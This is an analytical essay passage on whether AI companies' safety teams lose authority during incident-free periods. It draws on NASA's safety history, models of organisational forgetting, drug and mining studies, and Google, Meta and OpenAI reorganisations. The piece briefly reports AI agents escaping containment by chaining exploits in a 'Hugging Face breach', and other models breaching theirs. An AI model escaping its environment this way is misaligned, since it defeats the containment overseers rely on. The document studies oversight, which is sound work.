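The two groups also responded differently to accidents. Where the authority had kept its standing, an accident late in the simulation made NASA turn to it for solutions. The modellers inserted that accident themselves, according to their 2007 report, so its timing is not a prediction. Where the authority had collapsed, accidents still brought more money for safety analysis, but the authority no longer had the credibility to use it. Its overwhelmed staff issued large numbers of waivers, or permissions to fly without meeting a requirement. If AI companies behave similarly, an incident will help a safety team that has stayed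 credible through a quiet period much more than one that has already lost its best people.

Leveson and colleagues got less encouraging results from an earlier version of the model. Concern for safety rose above concern for performance only briefly after an accident, roughly until the shuttle flew again. Adding an independent authority lowered the risk, but the risk still climbed as the shuttle aged and people became complacent.

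The simulation shows that one set of plausible assumptions can produce either a lasting safety authority or a collapse, depending on the authority's resources and powers. It cannot show that quiet causes decline at real organisations, because authority fades in the model through a complacency loop that the researchers built into it. They based the model on interviews, accident reports and their own experience of NASA, and had experts review its parts. The 75% figure depends on the starting values they chose, so it does not estimate the odds that a real safety team will succeed. The timescale is also very different, since the simulation covers 1,000 months, or more than 80 years.

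Dulac and colleagues also looked for early signs of trouble. Waivers were a poor warning because they accumulated only when risk was already rising fast. A more promising sign was whether the authority could still recruit the best engineers, because employees know which jobs their colleagues respect. The same sign might work at an AI company, where outsiders can partly observe it, but pay and research trends also affect who applies.

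The authority's design also had a weakness. The engineers with formal power depended on "trusted agents", who themselves worked on the projects under review and had no protection from schedule pressure. An AI company would have the same problem if its independent safety reviewers relied on test results from people whose bonuses depended on the launch.

### The value of a protected minimum

In their 2007 report, Dulac and colleagues suggest anchoring safety work, perhaps through externally enforced standards, so that budget and schedule pressure cannot reduce it. A simple formula illustrates what an anchor could do. It is not fitted to data from any company. Let a team's authority after *t* quiet quarters be

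A = F + (1 − F)(1 − d)^t

Here A is the team's authority as a share of what it had when the quiet period began, so it starts at 1. F is the protected minimum, and *d* is the share of the unprotected part that the team loses each quarter. If *d* is 10% and nothing is protected, the team has 0.43 of its starting authority after eight quarters. With the same *d* and a protected minimum of 0.4, it has 0.66.

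| Quiet quarters | No minimum, 10% loss | No minimum, 5% loss | Minimum of 0.4, 10% loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.66 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| 8 | 0.43 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| 20 | 0.12 | 0.36 | 0.47 |

Over two years, halving the rate at which a team loses influence helps about as much as the protected minimum. A team might slow the loss by building trust and reminding managers what it has prevented. Over five years, the protected minimum helps more, because influence keeps falling even at the slower rate. A team that expects a long quiet period therefore has good reason to seek written rights and a secure budget while it still has the influence to get them.

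In practice, a safety team's authority would not decline this smoothly. A team may lose nothing for a year and then lose half its staff in one reorganisation. The minimum, F, is also permanent in the formula, but executives who can rewrite the company's safety rules can often remove it.

### What eight quiet quarters can show

Managers may reduce a safety team because two years without a serious incident seem to prove that the risk is low. They prove less than one might think. In this second illustration, the chance of a serious incident is *p* in every quarter, the quarters are independent, and the company notices every incident. The chance of eight quiet quarters is then (1 − p)^8. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives

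p = 1 − 0.05^(1/8) ≈ 0.31

Eight quarters without a serious incident are compatible, at 95% confidence, with an incident probability of up to 31% a quarter. If the true probability were higher, fewer than one in 20 companies would get through two years without an incident. At 31% a quarter, a company would have about a 77% chance of at least one serious incident in the following year. The true probability could also be close to zero, which would fit a quiet record even better. To lower the upper limit to 5% a quarter, the company would need 59 quiet quarters, or almost 15 years.

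The calculation also assumes that the risk stays the same, but AI companies keep replacing their models. If the company has used its strongest model for only two of the eight quarters, only those two provide direct evidence about that model, and the upper limit rises to 78%. The record provides no upper limit for a model that nobody has used yet.

Weak safeguards can also go untested when models aren't capable enough to break them. According to Barkett and colleagues, OpenAI's report on the Hugging Face breach describes agents that escaped by chaining several exploits together. A model that couldn't do this could have run in the same environment for years without incident, and staff would have learned little about whether the environment could contain a stronger model. Marais and Leveson similarly write that the faster technology advances, the further people's understanding of its dangers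 falls behind.

Some evidence carries over from older models. Years of operation can show whether monitoring tools work, whether staff report problems, and how quickly the company responds. Barkett and colleagues suggest treating earlier successful releases as "precedent rather than proof" and requiring new safety evidence for each more capable generation of systems.

### When less authority is reasonable

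A period may be quiet because the safety team is good at its job or because the company was lucky. The public record can be the same in both cases, but the internal records should differ. A careful company will have a long list of problems that staff found in testing and fixed. A short list at a lucky company may mean that nobody looked very hard.

Quiet periods also give a team time to gain influence through routine work, as the risk managers at the British bank Saxon did, and to settle disagreements before anyone has a launch date to meet. Even in the MIT simulation, the authority ended most runs weaker than at its peak but still effective.

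Some reduction in safety work may be rational. Suppose a manager initially thinks the chance of a serious incident each quarter is equally likely to be 5% or 20%. Eight quiet quarters are about four times as likely under the lower figure, so the manager should then be about 80% confident that the 5% figure is right. If the company's systems have not changed much, it makes sense to relax some precautions and move staff to newer risks. But some reductions are harder to undo than others. A company can restart a test within days, while rebuilding a team of specialists may take years.

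A safety team can also lose authority by using it badly. Dulac and colleagues' list of ways NASA's authority could fail includes forbidding safe decisions and taking too long to decide. Marais and Leveson describe a plant where managers respond to equipment breakdowns with more detailed procedures and closer supervision. Workers feel mistrusted, and some lose motivation or follow bad procedures blindly. A safety team that spends a quiet period adding forms to the launch process may get a similar response from engineers. Its loss of influence would then be weak evidence of the company's attitude to safety.

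### Does normalisation of deviance fit AI companies?

Barkett and colleagues believe that AI companies are already drifting in the way Vaughan described. They compare these companies with the organisations behind the Challenger disaster, the 1979 Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes. They find four mechanisms common to these cases: production pressure, false assurance from past success, erosion of independent oversight, and what Vaughan called structural secrecy, in which hierarchy and the division of labour keep safety information from the people who could act on it.

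They find all four at AI companies. Competition makes safety work look like an obstacle. Staff treat good test results and uneventful releases as evidence of safety, and researchers' concerns may not reach the people who decide on a release. The companies also define, carry out and enforce their own evaluations, much as Boeing employees did a lot of the certification work that the FAA nominally oversaw. Most worryingly, the paper concludes that a company could follow all its safety procedures and still drift towards disaster.

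The comparison is strongest for production pressure and false assurance, which need only a competitive business and a run of good luck. It is weaker for oversight and standards. Barkett and colleagues themselves call AI governance "embryonic", so there may have been little independent oversight to erode. NASA had mature procedures and Boeing had five decades of experience with the 737, but AI companies write their rules while they build the systems. When a company revises a threshold it set two years ago, it can be hard to tell whether it is excusing a deviation or correcting a bad first guess.

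Engineers could inspect a shuttle seal and measure its erosion, but AI models fail in more diffuse ways, and staff often cannot tell whether odd behaviour is a warning. Barkett and colleagues think this makes drift more dangerous. However, AI companies can run a model thousands of times in difficult tests before releasing it, which NASA could not do with a shuttle. A company that pays attention to the results can learn that something is wrong before an accident happens.

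Barkett and colleagues chose their three cases because investigators had documented them thoroughly. They say the cases establish how drift works but not how often it ends in failure. They also cite a review of 33 studies that found the same dynamics in every industry it examined, from healthcare to rail. The review makes the mechanisms more credible, but if drift is that common, finding it at an AI company is weak evidence that a disaster will follow.

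Barkett and colleagues' evidence from AI companies is also ambiguous. They say the Hugging Face breach shows that their concern is no longer hypothetical. The breach showed that OpenAI's containment could fail, but showing normalisation would require records of staff noticing smaller failures of the same kind and gradually coming to accept them. They acknowledge that organisations learning under difficult conditions could also revise their safety frameworks and lose safety researchers.

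They propose a partial test. A company that is learning would revise its policies after new safety information, while one that is normalising deviance would revise them after competitive events, in language that becomes more permissive over time. The test will be hard to apply because a rival's new model is often both a competitive event and a source of information about risk. OpenAI began rewriting its framework in August 2026, after the breach, which looks more like learning. But one revision cannot establish a pattern, and its timing does not show whether the new rules are stricter.

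## Do accidents restore safety staff's authority in other industries?

OpenAI's response to the Hugging Face breach is too recent to show whether an incident strengthens safety staff for long. Other industries have had many more accidents, and some researchers have followed organisations for years afterwards, but they mostly counted errors, patents, deaths or output. NASA is the case where investigators looked most closely at the safety staff themselves.

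### Drug companies after serious errors

*Organizational Oscillation Between Learning and Forgetting*, a 2015 paper by the management researchers Pamela Haunschild, Francisco Polidoro and David Chandler, draws on the Challenger and Columbia accidents to explain why organisations that change after a serious error often change back. In their account, the organisation at first concentrates on safety and neglects goals such as efficiency and innovation. Over time the focus on safety weakens, the other goals become more important again, and the resulting activities lead to another error.

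They then tested the idea on every pharmaceutical company that introduced a drug with Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approval in the United States between 1997 and 2004. Of these 146 companies, 48 had a serious drug error, according to UT Austin News' *On Anniversary of Challenger Explosion, Study Examines Why Organizations Repeat Big Mistakes*. An error could be a withdrawal from the market for safety reasons, the FDA's refusal to approve a new drug, or a new boxed warning on a drug's label. The count therefore combines withdrawals of drugs that had already reached patients with refusals that stopped drugs before they did.

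The researchers used patent applications to measure a company's focus on innovation, and drug testing and scientific articles connected to new clinical trials to measure its focus on safety. After a serious error, companies applied for significantly fewer patents, did more testing and published more of these articles. The shift then faded. The data cover eight years, so they can show a company's caution declining over a few years, but not a cycle as long as the 17 years between the two shuttle accidents.

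The study measures a company's focus, not the power of its safety staff. A company might run more trials because its drug-safety department now wins more arguments, because the chief executive is frightened, or because the FDA wants more data. Patent applications might fall because the error cost the company money. The study is good evidence that errors temporarily change what companies work on, but it doesn't show whether a safety officer who objected to a launch in the year after an error was more likely to win.

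The researchers attribute forgetting to factors including staff turnover, reorganisations, pressure from investors, new executives, and complacency after a long period without errors. Polidoro, in *Never Again… Until Next Time*, considers complacency the most common. In The Daily Texan's *Researchers study shuttle explosions to explain why organizations repeat mistakes* (2016), he explains that a reorganisation changes how people communicate, so an organisation can forget something that individual employees still know. He also points out that the effort to correct a problem can create a false sense of security. An AI company that appoints a safety committee after an incident may relax for the same reason.

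Polidoro doubts that a company can concentrate equally on safety and innovation. UT Austin News quotes him saying "there was no single data point in our entire sample to support that". In CU Denver Business School's *Study Examines Why Organizations Repeat Big Mistakes* (2016), Chandler attributes this to limited resources. The study's measures may exaggerate the conflict, though, because clinical trials and patentable research compete for some of the same money and scientists. At an AI company, fixing a model that ignores its instructions can serve both goals, since customers want the fix too.

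Executives' attention may also fade before an organisation has finished learning. Liu and Triantis's *A Dynamic Model on Organizational Learning and Forgetting based on “Serious” Errors* turns the theory into a simulation. When a serious error hits the simulated firm in month 20, attention to safety jumps immediately and then falls, while safety knowledge keeps growing for a while after attention peaks. If no further errors occur, both eventually return to zero. Liu and Triantis used no new data and have not validated the simulation against real organisations, but a lag between attention and knowledge is plausible. A company can announce a new safety team within a week of an accident and still be recruiting its members a year later, when executives may care less.

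### NASA from the Apollo fire to Challenger

Haunschild, Polidoro and Chandler drew their theory from NASA, so NASA's history cannot also confirm it. The history is useful mainly for its detail about safety staff's authority. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) describes the agency's safety organisation from its beginnings in 1958 through three fatal accidents.

At first, safety staff had little standing of their own. A small Office of Reliability and Quality Assurance was funded by the human space flight programme and had disappeared from the organisation charts by 1963. For the next few years, contractors and project offices handled safety in their own work.

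In January 1967 a fire in a test capsule killed three Apollo astronauts. Congress created the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, a committee of senior advisers, and made NASA set up separate safety offices at its headquarters and at each human space flight centre. The new offices gave safety staff a recognised place in the agency, but their funding was still tied to the programmes they oversaw.

Challenger exploded 19 years later. The Rogers Commission, which investigated the accident, described a "silent safety" system that budget cuts had left short of people, resources, independence and authority. It recommended a new safety office whose head would report directly to NASA's administrator and have direct authority over safety throughout the agency. The office would be independent of the programmes and have enough staff to do its job.

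In July 1986, less than six months after the Challenger accident, NASA's administrator, James Fletcher, created a headquarters safety office. Its head promptly began studies of in-flight anomalies, overtime, spare parts and landing safety, but did not have direct authority over safety work across the agency. Safety staff elsewhere still depended on other programmes and centres for money.

In 1990 the General Accounting Office, which audited federal agencies for Congress, concluded that NASA still had no independent and effective safety organisation. Safety offices at the field centres got most of their funds from the activities they were supposed to check. The auditors suggested that most NASA safety managers thought central funding would secure their independence. NASA still had not introduced it when the Columbia board reported in 2003.

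Four years after Challenger, auditors described a weakness that investigators would find again after Columbia. The Challenger accident had given safety staff a more senior leader and more tasks, but programme managers still had power over their budget. This timing does not quite fit a cycle in which authority recovers after an accident and then slowly declines.

### The cuts of the 1990s and the loss of Columbia

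In 1996 NASA made one contractor responsible for overseeing production, safety and costs on the shuttle, while NASA monitored safety through reviews and metrics. The agency dropped tens of thousands of mandatory inspection points. Experienced engineers changed jobs, and less experienced ones took over management roles. The damage was hard to see at the time, and that November the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel concluded that the changes had not created unacceptable risks.

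Several close calls led NASA to commission another review in 1999, and this one was much harsher. The reviewers found that the shuttle programme was using past success to justify taking more risk, and that its safety organisation was not independent enough. NASA formed a team to respond, and the team called for better communication and a culture of trust and openness. In 2000 the agency also proposed safety upgrades to keep the shuttle flying until at least 2012, but deferred or rejected almost all of them.

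In 2002 a task force noted that NASA still had no truly independent safety function with the authority to halt a critical part of a mission. It suggested giving such a function one of three "keys" to a launch, with NASA and its contractor holding the other two. Neither the task force nor NASA's own safety staff had the power to make the agency act on their advice.

In January 2003 a piece of insulating foam struck the space shuttle Columbia during launch. The shuttle broke up on its return to Earth, killing all seven people on board. Safety staff had been present when engineers and managers discussed the foam during the mission, but the Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that they were largely silent. The way NASA funded and organised safety work helps explain their silence. Programmes bought safety services from NASA's centres, so the people under review were paying the reviewers.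 The shuttle programme manager had only one person on his safety staff. One division chief at the Johnson Space Center represented the centre, the shuttle programme and headquarters at different points in the safety process, and had to give an independent assessment of work they were also responsible for.

The lack of independent safety staff affected the analysis of the foam strike. Boeing engineers estimated the damage with the Crater model, although the foam was 400 times larger than the objects the model was designed for. NASA had recently predicted that moving this work from California to Houston would increase risk, because few experienced engineers were willing to relocate. Nobody in Houston asked the California team for help, and safety staff provided no extra oversight. When other engineers asked for photographs that might have shown the shuttle was in danger, managers refused, so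 the engineers had to prove the danger without them.

Exceptions had also become routine. Of 4,222 items whose failure could destroy the shuttle and kill its crew, 3,233 had waivers. More than a third of these waivers had not been reviewed in ten years.

Hindsight probably explains little of what the board found, even though investigators who look for organisational weakness after a disaster will usually find some. The reviews of 1990, 1999 and 2002 had reached similar conclusions before the accident.

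### The authority that NASA's investigators wanted

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board recommended an independent technical authority that would set the shuttle's technical requirements and alone could waive them. The authority would also decide what counted as an anomaly and verify that each launch was ready. It would have no responsibility for costs or schedules. Headquarters would fund it directly, which addressed the funding problem that NASA had left unsolved after Challenger.

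The board took ideas from the navy's submarine safety programme and from the Aerospace Corporation, which independently checks US Air Force launches. It put the failure rate for launches with such checks at 2.9%, compared with 14.6% in the commercial sector. The checks may account for only part of the difference, because the two groups may have had different rockets and budgets.

NASA's plan relied on "trusted agents" inside the projects under review, which made the authority less separate than the board had wanted. The shuttle could not provide a long test of the arrangement, because it last flew in 2011, eight years after the accident.

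Thirteen years after the Columbia accident, Polidoro wrote in *On Challenger Anniversary, We Need to Remember Lessons* (2016) that NASA seemed to have learned that its attention can shift to costs and schedules when it goes a while without visible failures. Knowing this should help, but NASA also had a clear account of its funding problem in 1990 and did not fix it.

### How long lessons last in mines and rocketry

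Coal mines have had enough accidents for researchers to make statistical comparisons. In *These Lives Will Not Be Lost in Vain*, Madsen (2009) studied whether US coal-mining organisations get better at preventing disasters after having one, and whether they learn from each other's disasters. According to BYU, Madsen's university, a fatal accident in a mine reduced the likelihood of another by about 85%. The effect faded and was gone after five years.

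Such a large reduction suggests that mines did more than make announcements, but it does not show that managers learned anything lasting. A mine that works more slowly after a disaster, or that inspectors visit constantly, will probably have fewer accidents even if its managers learn nothing lasting.

There is some evidence that mines slow down after a disaster in their state. *Productivity, Safety, and Regulation in Underground Coal Mining* reports that in the second year after a disaster, productivity at mines in the same state was down by 11% and accident rates were down by between 18% and 80%. The number of managers also seems to have risen. This could mean that more people had time to supervise safety, but it doesn't show whether they could overrule anyone.

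Using published values for preventing deaths and injuries, the same working paper estimates that the lost productivity cost 2.51 times as much as the safety improvement was worth. On those figures, mines may have been right to relax somewhat in later years. The argument is weaker in an industry where one rare accident could do more harm than all the ordinary ones combined, because a few years of accident rates are little help in estimating how likely such an accident is.

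Lessons from failed rocket launches may last longer. Madsen and Desai studied more than 4,600 orbital launches by nine countries between 1957 and 2004, of which 426 failed. After a year, organisations still had 89% of the knowledge they had gained from failures but only 34% of the knowledge from successes, according to the business magazine strategy+business. If those rates stayed constant, knowledge from a failure would halve in about six years and knowledge from a success in about eight months. About 14% of the knowledge from a failure would remain after 17 years, the time between the two shuttle accidents.

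That extrapolation is rough, since the researchers' figures cover only the first year. Neither figure gives the rate at which safety staff lose authority. The coal figure measures accidents. The rocket figure measures knowledge, and an engineer who remembers why a rule exists may still be unable to enforce it.

### Accidents and near misses that change little

Whether an accident strengthens safety staff depends partly on what people think caused it. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, many investigators identify the part that broke, then the person closest to the failure, such as an engineer who miscalculated or an operator who missed a signal. The organisation repairs the part, retrains or replaces the person, and believes the problem is solved. Its executives then see little reason to give safety staff a larger budget or more say over launches.

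Other research suggests that the cause matters. Liu and Triantis cite a 2023 study by Park and colleagues that distinguished between what organisations learn from failures with different root causes. According to BYU, Madsen recommended overhauling accident investigations and paying more attention to what mines could learn from minor accidents.

An AI company might blame a breach on a wrong setting and the engineer who chose it, then correct the setting and leave its evaluators' powers unchanged. Sometimes this would be the right response, because an incident with a simple cause does not always call for a reorganisation. But a company's leaders have an interest in the narrow explanation, since a broader one may include their own decisions.

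Managers can dismiss a near miss even more easily. Two missions before Columbia's last flight, foam from the shuttle's tank struck one of the booster rockets. Managers repeated earlier assessments of foam loss and approved the next launch. When that flight succeeded, they did not discuss the strike at Columbia's readiness review. After foam hit Columbia too, the head of the mission management team looked up the earlier argument for flying and called it "lousy" in an email. Vaughan saw in these decisions the same normalisation of deviance as in the years before Challenger.

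According to Liu and Triantis, studies of airlines, mines and orbital launches show that organisations have a stronger impetus to learn when a failure is more severe. So a safety team that prevents severe failures also prevents the events most likely to renew its influence. In Liu and Triantis's simulation, the firm that puts safety first has fewer errors than the one that puts profit first, and ends up with less knowledge from failure.

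An organisation also needs people who can act on what it learns. *Opportunity, motivation and ability to learn from failures and errors*, by Dahlin, Chuang and Roulet, reviews the research under those three headings. An accident can give an organisation the opportunity and motivation to learn, but its ability to do so depends largely on the specialists it already employs. Similarly, in the simulation of NASA's authority, accidents helped the authority only when it had kept its credibility.

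### How far these findings apply to AI companies

The pharmaceutical study included 48 companies with serious errors, and the rocket study included 426 failures. Only a few companies build the most capable AI models, and some of their best-documented incidents happened within months of each other in 2026. With so few companies, a new chief executive or a large investment could explain any change in a safety team's influence after an incident. When incidents come close together, there is also no quiet period in which to see whether that influence fades.

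AI companies release products much more often than NASA launched shuttles. How this affects safety staff depends on whether concern after an incident fades with time or with each uneventful release. Suppose the effect of an incident halves after every ten uneventful releases (an invented figure). An organisation that launches five times a year would lose half the effect in two years, but one that releases monthly would lose it in ten months. If concern fades with time instead, frequent releases would help safety staff, because they could use their extra influence on more products before it faded. OpenAI was preparing to release Astra when the Hugging Face breach happened, so the breach may have affected the release decision while executives were still worried.

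Rapid AI development also makes some lessons from accidents obsolete. A coal mine can benefit from better ventilation for as long as it operates, but an AI company may need new protections for its next model, and its safety staff need the authority to demand them.

Regulators and lawmakers were involved in many of the changes in other industries. The FDA could refuse to approve a drug, mines faced safety regulation, and Congress made NASA create separate safety offices after the Apollo fire. Some of what looks like learning may therefore have been compliance. AI companies have legal duties too, and OpenAI wrote its governance framework to meet some of them, but no US agency approves each frontier model before release as the FDA approves each drug. Without that pressure, AI companies' response to an incident might be weaker or fade sooner.

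NASA is a closer comparison in this respect because it approved its own launches, and its record is discouraging. An AI company could easily have the same funding problem, however often it had incidents. If a company creates a safety office after an incident, outsiders should ask who funds it and whether that person also has a launch date to meet.

The largest difference between AI and other industries may be how visible the harm is. Everyone could see that NASA had lost a shuttle, and a mine cannot easily hide the deaths of its workers. Breaches by AI models can go unnoticed. Anthropic found its models' breaches only when it looked for them after OpenAI's disclosure. Harm from drugs can also be hard to see, because a patient who falls ill may not suspect the medicine. Drug companies still responded to serious errors, perhaps because a withdrawal or boxed warning turned scattered injuries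 into a public event. AI companies have more freedom to decide whether a model's strange behaviour counts as an incident, so a company with a weak safety team may recognise fewer of the incidents that could strengthen the team.

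## Did AI companies cut their safety teams back in quiet periods?

Between December 2020 and July 2026, Google, Meta and OpenAI repeatedly merged, dispersed or closed teams that worked on the dangers of AI. They mostly did so when no incident had their leaders' attention, and before OpenAI knew about the Hugging Face breach. The timing fits the theory that quiet periods weaken safety staff, but competition between the companies, product launches, occasional cost-cutting and the fight among OpenAI's leaders for control of the company could also explain the changes.

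### Google's Ethical AI team

In December 2020 Timnit Gebru, who led Google's Ethical AI team with Margaret Mitchell, left after a dispute over a paper critical of the company's technology. Executives had demanded that she retract it or remove the Google authors' names. *Google’s A.I. ethics team saga takes another turn* (Grant and Bass, 2021) reports that Gebru said Google fired her by email, while Google said it had accepted her resignation. In February 2021 Google fired Mitchell, saying that she had taken confidential documents and other employees' private data from its networks. Mitchell said she had used software to search emails for examples of discrimination against Gebru, according to *Google fires another co-lead of its A.I. ethics research group* (Kahn, 2021).

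The day before it confirmed Mitchell's dismissal, Google put its responsible-AI teams under one vice president, Marian Croak. In May she announced that her team would double to 200 researchers. She also said that Google's chief executive had promised the team a larger operating budget (Mickle, 2021, *Google Plans To Double AI Ethics Research Staff*). No model had caused serious harm, so this was not an incident in the sense used here. But the bad publicity seems to have affected Google's promises in a similar way to an incident.

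People disagreed about whether Google kept its promise to double its AI ethics team. Alex Hanna, a former member of the Ethical AI team, said in Tech Brew's *One year after promising to double AI ethics team* (2022) that the doubling "definitely hasn't happened". But she had left that February, and Google had never set a deadline. In March 2022, Google said that Croak's team and a separate governance team had more than 200 people combined (Jana, 2022, *Lift as you lead*), so Croak's own team was probably still short of 200.

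Access to products may have mattered more than headcount. Blake Lemoine, an engineer in Croak's division whom Google had just placed on leave, told Tech Brew that product teams did not need an ethics review from the division, so its staff had to persuade them that ethics would improve the product. The exceptions were teams such as YouTube and Safe Search, which heard from customers when something went wrong and asked for reviews themselves. This is slight evidence that regular news of failures sustains demand for safety advice.

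### Meta's two closures

In September 2022, Meta disbanded its Responsible Innovation team, which looked for ethical problems in products such as Facebook and Instagram. Fortune (2022) linked the decision to cost-cutting while Meta's profits and share price were falling.

In November 2023 Meta also broke up its Responsible AI team, which worked to understand and prevent harms from the company's AI. Meta said it wanted to bring the team's members closer to core product development, according to The Financial Express' *Meta moves members of its Responsible AI team* (2023). Most joined the generative-AI group, and some went to AI infrastructure. Reuters noted that Meta was moving resources to generative AI and had begun releasing AI tools for advertisers the month before.

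Meta's staff kept their jobs, but most of them moved to the group whose products they had been assessing. Outsiders cannot tell whether these employees gained or lost influence without knowing how often Meta changed a product on their advice before and after the move.

### Superalignment and its 20% of computing power

OpenAI announced its Superalignment team in July 2023, led by its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and the alignment researcher Jan Leike. The company promised the team "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Fortune (2024) that the team never received that share. It got much less, from an ordinary computing budget that OpenAI reassessed every quarter. Quartz reported that leaders also repeatedly refused the team's requests for GPUs, the processors that train and run AI models.

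One person told Fortune that OpenAI had never made clear whether the promise meant 20% in each of the four years or 5% a year. The promise also covered only a share of the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023, and the company kept acquiring more. As a hypothetical example, if OpenAI's capacity doubled every year, the full 20% would amount to 10% of the total after one year and 2.5% after three. If the promise meant 5% a year, the team's share would be 2.5% after one year.

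daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent* summarises a New Yorker investigation that put the team's actual share at 1–2%. This is below even the less generous reading, unless OpenAI's capacity grew about threefold or more in the first year. Few people who heard the promise in 2023 would have expected so little.

Sutskever and Leike resigned from OpenAI in May 2024. Leike wrote that in recent years "safety culture and processes" had taken second place to "shiny products" (Goldman and Kahn, 2024). OpenAI then dissolved their team and said it would spread the work across its research. Other safety teams remained, including Preparedness (Daily Maverick, 2024).

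If Fortune's sources are right, Superalignment is a poor example of drift, because OpenAI never gave the team most of the computing power it had promised and so could not have taken that power away in a quiet period. A quiet period might still explain why nobody forced the company to deliver it.

### The fall in OpenAI's long-term safety staff

Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who left OpenAI in April 2024, gave the best-known estimate of the company's loss of safety staff that year. *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) reports his August estimate that about 16 of the roughly 30 people who had worked on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI) remained. OpenAI defines AGI as autonomous systems that can do most economically valuable work.

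Kokotajlo had left OpenAI four months earlier and was a critic of the company, but he still had friends working there. The article also names ten other people who had left, which makes a fall of about 14 believable. An OpenAI spokesperson defended the company's safety record but did not offer a different count. The estimate excludes people who worked on the safety of existing products, so it does not mean that OpenAI lost half of all its safety staff.

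OpenAI grew from about 770 employees in November 2023 to about 1,700 in October 2024. By Kokotajlo's numbers, long-term safety staff fell from about 4% to about 1% of the company. He described "people sort of individually giving up" rather than a round of layoffs. This decline resembles the loss of status and staff in Leveson and colleagues' model of NASA.

In October 2024 Miles Brundage, OpenAI's senior adviser for AGI readiness, resigned, and OpenAI dispersed his team, which had advised on how prepared the company and the world were for AGI. The team's economists moved under the new chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji, but Brundage did not say where the others would go (Fortune, 2024). In his farewell message he said he wanted more freedom to publish and had already told executives and the board much of what he thought. He also wrote that he was excited to see OpenAI invest more in safety,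 so his exit was much less of a protest than Leike's.

Some of Brundage's projects went to Mission Alignment, a team OpenAI had announced a month earlier. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported that by February 2026 the company had disbanded that team too and moved its seven employees elsewhere. Its leader, Joshua Achiam, became chief futurist. Mission Alignment promoted OpenAI's stated mission of making AGI benefit everyone, while Superalignment, the team Gizmodo says it apparently succeeded, did technical research on controlling AGI. Closing Mission Alignment is therefore weaker evidence than closing Superalignment that OpenAI was losing its ability to find dangers in its models.

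### The case for merging safety and research

In July 2026 OpenAI put its safety teams under Mia Glaese, its head of alignment, and expanded her job to vice president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, who had led safety systems since 2024, left the company. Saachi Jain became interim head of safety systems, reporting to Glaese. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) reports that this was the second time in under two years that OpenAI had placed its safety organisation under a research leader.

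Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, argued that integrating safety work with model development would help safety staff. In a memo quoted in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026), he wrote that faster training and shorter release cycles at OpenAI made safety work harder to coordinate. In a statement quoted in ThePrint's *OpenAI safety chief Johannes Heidecke to leave firm after reshuffle* (2026), he said the integration would give safety work "an earlier and more direct role" in model, product and launch decisions.

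The ethics workers whom Ali and colleagues interviewed had a similar problem, since product teams often consulted them only after training a model. Google's experience also supports Chen's view, because Croak's division belonged to the research organisation and had to persuade product teams one at a time. Glaese came from alignment, so the merger gave a safety specialist authority over research, which could make it easier to change a training plan.

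The risk is that disagreements between safety and research are now settled lower in the company. If the two departments have separate heads who cannot agree, an executive above both has to hear the dispute. When both groups report to Glaese, she can settle it herself, and she has research deadlines to meet. The Safety Advisory Group is still another route to OpenAI's leaders, but it can only advise them.

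Gizmodo found no direct evidence that OpenAI had reorganised to remove safety procedures and launch products faster. There is also little evidence that launch decisions improved, because the Hugging Face breach followed within the month and any later change could be a result of it.

### The six main cases

| Team and date | Task | What changed | Company's reason | What else was happening | Part of influence affected |
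|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Ethical AI, December 2020 to February 2021 | Research on the harms of AI | Both leaders left; Google merged its responsible-AI teams | Better coordination | Dispute over a critical paper; staff protests | Reporting line; later, promised resources |
| Meta Responsible AI, November 2023 | Preventing harm from Meta's AI | Most staff joined the generative-AI group | Closer to product development | Resources moving to generative AI; new advertising tools | Reporting line; possibly earlier consultation |
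| OpenAI Superalignment, May 2024 | Control of future AI systems | Both leaders resigned; OpenAI closed the team | Spread the work across research | Aftermath of the board crisis; product launches | Resources; reporting line |
| OpenAI AGI Readiness, October 2024 | Advice on preparing for AGI | Leader resigned; staff dispersed | No specific reason | New funding; plans for a for-profit structure | Reporting line |
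| OpenAI Mission Alignment, by February 2026 | Promoting OpenAI's mission | Seven staff moved; leader became chief futurist | No specific reason | Push to improve ChatGPT | Reporting line |
| OpenAI safety teams, July 2026 | Alignment, safeguards and tests of dangerous capabilities | Safety joined research under one vice president | Earlier role in launch decisions | Faster training and releases; other executives leaving | Reporting line; timing |

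The coordination reason in the first row comes from Google's *2021 AI Principles Progress Update* (2021). All six reorganisations changed a reporting line, which is the part of a team's influence that outsiders can see most easily. None is known to have removed a written power to stop a release, though most of these teams probably had no such power.

### Competition

If competition caused the cuts, other research that did not help a company's main product should also have suffered, and at OpenAI it did. In December 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, sent a "code red" memo that directed staff towards improving ChatGPT, according to Dataconomy. TechBriefly (2026) reported that OpenAI refused or reduced funding requests from researchers who did not work on language models, and that the teams behind the video tool Sora and the image generator DALL-E were short of resources. OpenAI also wound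 down several projects unrelated to language. Chen told the Financial Times that the company remained committed to long-term research.

Mission Alignment closed about two months after the memo. Competition explains OpenAI's general direction well, but reassigning seven people would have freed few resources for ChatGPT. Competition was also intense in 2023, when OpenAI founded Superalignment and promised it computing power.

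### Cost-cutting

Meta's 2022 closure fits this explanation best, because the company was reducing its spending at the time. The 2023 reorganisation fits less well, since Meta moved people to other groups and kept paying them.

OpenAI raised $6.6 billion in the month that it dispersed AGI Readiness, and it more than doubled its staff in about a year. But its computing power was limited, and a company can ration GPUs even while its revenue is growing. A researcher who wanted GPUs to study future risks was competing with colleagues who wanted them for the next product.

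### Product launches

A launch can shift attention away from safety work, but it also creates demand for some kinds of it. When a company releases models more often, it needs people to test each one and build its filters, but it has less immediate use for research on systems that may be years away. OpenAI broadly fit this pattern in 2024, when it closed its Superalignment and AGI Readiness teams but kept Preparedness, whose staff tested models before release. Meta likewise moved its safety staff towards its new products.

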